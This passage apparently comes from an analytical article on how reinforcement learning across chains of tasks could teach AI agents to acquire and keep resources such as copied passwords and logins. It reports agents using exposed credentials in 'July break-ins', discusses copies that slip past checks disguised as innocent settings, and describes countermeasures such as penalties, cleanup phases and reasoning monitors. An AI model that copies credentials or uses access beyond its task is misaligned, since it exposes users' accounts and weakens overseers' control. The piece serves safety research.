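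Quick acquisitions, such as copying a password, are different. If copying the password lowers the chance of passing by only 0.1 points, the loss is hardly detectable in training with episode-only credit. With credit across a chain of four tasks, copying it in the first task raises the average reward by about 3.7 points. That difference would be twice its standard error after about 360 chains in which the model copies the password and 360 in which it doesn't. Chain training could therefore teach a model fairly quickly to copy passwords, if the model already copies them sometimes.

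The return formula is less suitable for longer chains because it credits an early action with more rewards that the action may not have affected. Chen and colleagues suggest discounting later rewards or counting only a limited number of them. Either change would also make fewer acquisitions worthwhile. If each attempt got credit for itself and the next four tasks, the detour would earn back at most 20 of the 30 points lost to it, however long the chain.

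Even an agent that learns continually in a world that never resets may get no credit for the later effects of its actions. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update the model from users' reactions about every two hours. But the reward depends on a single suggestion, so training doesn't directly teach the model to prepare for later ones.

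The systems combine these conditions differently:

| System | What carries over | Who can use it | Where credit stops | What discourages leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A text note | Later tasks in the same chain | At the end of the chain | A penalty for long notes |
| Muhtar and colleagues | Text entries in a store | All parallel runs | For the actor, at the end of its episode; for the writer, after the attempt that uses its entry | A negative reward for the writer if that attempt fails |
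| Beechey and colleagues | Files, copied text and changes to online accounts | Later tasks on the same phone or account | At the end of the task | Cleanup phases in some tasks, and occasional full resets |

Of these, the FrozenLake chains are the most likely to reward acquisition, because the run that gives something up also benefits later and gets credit for it. Testing whether acquisition follows would require an environment with a useful login and no penalty for saving it.

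### Training against acquisition

Training with persistent state also lets developers see what an agent keeps and penalize needless copies that would have carried over to later tasks. For example, developers can leave an unneeded login visible during the first of a chain of tasks, check the agent's note before the second, and lower the reward if the note contains the login.

The Huawei system provides some evidence that agents can learn to clean up after themselves. Beechey and colleagues divide certain tasks into phases. The agent first sets up what it needs, then does the task, and finally restores the phone, for example by deleting a file it created. It must complete each phase before starting the next. In a test with eight tasks, four of which included a cleanup phase, the agent got better at cleaning up during training and did about as well on the main tasks as with ordinary resets.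 But it was removing things it had made as part of its task, so the test does not show whether it would also delete a copy it had made for its own later use.

Eysenbach and colleagues also use their second policy to prevent actions that would be hard to undo. Before the first policy takes an action, the second estimates how well it could restore the starting position afterwards, and takes over if the estimate is too low. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A similar check might stop a coding agent from sending a password to a stranger, which can't be undone. It would be less useful for stopping the agent from saving a password in its own folder, because the copy is easy to delete.

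Penalties have to outweigh the benefit of keeping something, and that benefit grows with the length of the chain. Suppose developers deduct one task's full reward each time they catch the agent copying a password. With the numbers above, they would have to catch about 15% of copies to make copying unprofitable in a chain of four tasks, 35% in a chain of eight, and 95% in a chain of 20. Longer chains therefore need larger penalties or more thorough checks. Text notes are fairly easy to check, but an agent with a whole computer has many more places to put things. Training would also reinforce any copying that the checks miss, such as a password saved as an innocent-looking setting.

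The mixture of training environments matters too. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues analyze a simple learner with two situations and two actions. A different action is better in each situation, earning a reward of 0.6 rather than 0.4. The learner chooses the better action in each situation when both are equally common in training. But if one situation makes up 70% or more of training and a penalty keeps the learner's weights small, the learner strongly prefers the action suited to that situation, even in the other one.

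The learner has only four adjustable numbers, so any comparison with a language model is loose. But if most training environments reward an agent for keeping whatever is useful and only a few penalize it for keeping logins, the agent might keep logins too. With the opposite mixture, it might rarely write anything down, which would defeat the purpose of training on chains. Muhtar and colleagues use an even split for a different purpose. They run half of the actor's attempts without entries from the store, because an actor that always had them came to depend on them and learned less.

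After the July break-ins, OpenAI said it was developing environments to teach models to stay within their original task and permissions, even after they discover exposed credentials. It is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent carries out a task and reward it for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning that involves tools.

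OpenAI gave no results from the new environments when it announced them. It describes them as training for long tasks, so they may mainly discourage agents from using credentials within the same episode. That would still be valuable, because training can reward such use even when the environment resets between episodes. To discourage agents from saving credentials for later tasks, the environments would also need to let state persist between tasks, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they do.

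Training that continues after deployment would make all of this harder to check. Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that fixed models are safer because developers can test them thoroughly before release. They argue that a fixed model becomes less reliable as the world changes, or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback model in case the learner misbehaves. This answer is reasonable for a robot whose joints wear out, but less convincing for acquisition. An agent that left every stray login alone in a test in March could, if its credit span is long enough, learn from months of customers' work that saved logins help.
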